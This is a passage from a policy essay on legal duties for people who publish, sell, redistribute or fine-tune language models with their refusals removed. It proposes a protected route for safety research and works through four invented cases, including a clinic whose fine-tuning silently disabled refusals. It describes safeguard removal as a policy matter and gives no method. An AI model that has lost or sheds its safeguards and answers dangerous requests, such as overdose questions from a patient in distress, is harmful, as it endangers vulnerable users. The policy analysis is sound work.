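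Hosts should publish their decisions too, with reasons. If Hugging Face had given its reason for the October takedown, other publishers would know what the policy forbids and complainants would know what to report. The company was more open about a July breach of its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which appeared in the same week as the discovery, described how the intruder got in through a malicious dataset and stated that the company had found no tampering with public models. A similar short account after each major takedown would be enough.

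### A protected route for research and testing

All of these duties could hinder people who are trying to make models or computers safer. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) recounts, for example, how the safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July breach. Hugging Face's staff turned to the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, so the case is evidence for giving defenders less restricted access to AI, but not specifically for publishing models with their safeguards removed.

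Legislators could protect research in which people remove safeguards from models on machines they control, test only systems they have permission to test, and do not pass on dangerous weights. The protection should apply automatically to anyone who meets these conditions. A permit system would be slow, could count as a prior restraint in the United States, and would favour large institutions. Researchers would also need to be free to publish their findings. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) explains how refusal works, and a law that discouraged such papers would leave developers knowing less about their own safeguards.

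Hosts and sellers would carry most of the burden, since they would have to vet people who want access to restricted models. Original developers could share it by giving approved testers versions with fewer refusals. The route isn't meant to stop anyone, and some people would abuse it by posing as researchers, as users already do in their prompts. The conditions limit the damage, because an impostor who publishes the weights or attacks a stranger's network loses the protection.

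### Four cases

The table applies the duties to four invented suppliers and users, who differ mainly in what they know and how much control they keep.

| Duty | Hobbyist with a free tool | Firm selling access | Automatic redistributor | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marketing for unlawful use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing to market |
| Honest labelling | Describe the tool's function | Tell customers what is missing | Carry over the original label | Once it discovers the loss |
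| Access for identified users only | No | Through customer checks | For the most capable models | No |
| Customer checks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Action on notice | Answer complaints | Suspend abusive customers | Remove or restrict copies | Repair or withdraw the model |
| Records and incident reports | No | Yes | List of source models | Test results and model versions |
| Protected research route | Can use it | Serves approved testers | Rarely relevant | Not needed |

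Suppose a hobbyist who dislikes corporate control of AI publishes a free tool that removes refusals from any language model. The hobbyist doesn't mention crime and never sees what people do with the tool. The hobbyist should only have to describe the tool accurately, give a contact, and avoid promoting it for unlawful use. The hobbyist could also have the tool write a standard label into every model it produces. Users could delete the labelling code, but many would leave it alone, so one popular tool could label thousands of models.

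A programmer who publishes a removal tool would not be responsible for fraud just because a stranger recommended it on a crime forum. If the programmer then joined the forum and helped its members set up scam calls, prosecutors could use that as evidence of intent without treating the code itself as illegal. The tool would stay available in either case, so duties on tool authors cannot replace testing by the model's original developer before release.

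A company that sells subscription access to a large model with its safeguards removed knows its customers and can shut down any account, so nearly every duty applies to it. If a new customer claims to be a security tester and asks for help breaking into company networks, the company should confirm that the customer's business exists, ask for proof that its clients have agreed to the tests, and keep a record of the decision.

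A novelist who wants violent scenes needs much less scrutiny. It would be enough for the firm to confirm a payment method and supply a model that still refuses to write attack code. Neither customer needs help with biological weapons, so the firm should keep those refusals for everyone. If it learned of an attack by the supposed tester, it would suspend the account and report what it knew. Reasonable checks would give the firm a good defence against a claim of negligence, which it would not have if it had deliberately avoided learning who its customers were.

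**The redistributor.** An enthusiast runs a program that finds popular models, compresses them and uploads the results without anyone looking at them. It has published thousands of models, including a few hundred whose safeguards had been removed. The enthusiast does not know what is in each file because the process is automated, but automation also makes the duties easy to carry out. The program can copy the source model's label and hold back models that the host has restricted. It can also check once a day whether the host has removed any source models, and hide its copies of them until any appeal is over.

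These checks would take only a few lines of code and could affect a large share of the copies in circulation, because a few accounts make most of them. Hugging Face already bans unauthorised automated tools, so it could make the checks a condition of uploading in bulk. The checks would still miss unlabelled stripped models. If the enthusiast received a specific complaint about one of those, they would know about it and should take the copies down.

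A clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on 5,000 answered messages from patients. The clinic tests the new version and finds that it gives correct information about appointments and common medicines. Nobody notices that the model has mostly stopped refusing dangerous requests until a patient in distress asks about overdoses and gets a direct answer.

Duties on marketing, access and customers would not have prevented this, because the clinic was not supplying a stripped model and did not know it had one. Retesting the model's refusals after fine-tuning probably would have. The law firm Akerman suggests that organisations ask whether they use open-weight models, who could alter the weights, and whether contracts with suppliers cover stripped models. They are sensible questions, but they focus on unauthorised changes and omit the possibility that the organisation's own fine-tuning weakened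 the model's safeguards.

When the clinic discovers the fault, it should return to the earlier version, keep a copy of the faulty one for investigators, and search its records for other patients who may have received harmful answers. It may owe compensation if a reasonable clinic would have retested. It does not deserve the account bans or penalties meant for people who sell stripped models to criminals.

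Suppose the clinic had also shared its model on Hugging Face to help other clinics. The host should then send a notice and allow a few days for repair, as California now does for missing image labels. No further action would be needed if the clinic replaced the file. If it read the notice and left the model online, it would be knowingly publishing a model without working refusals, and the host could treat it like anyone else who does so.
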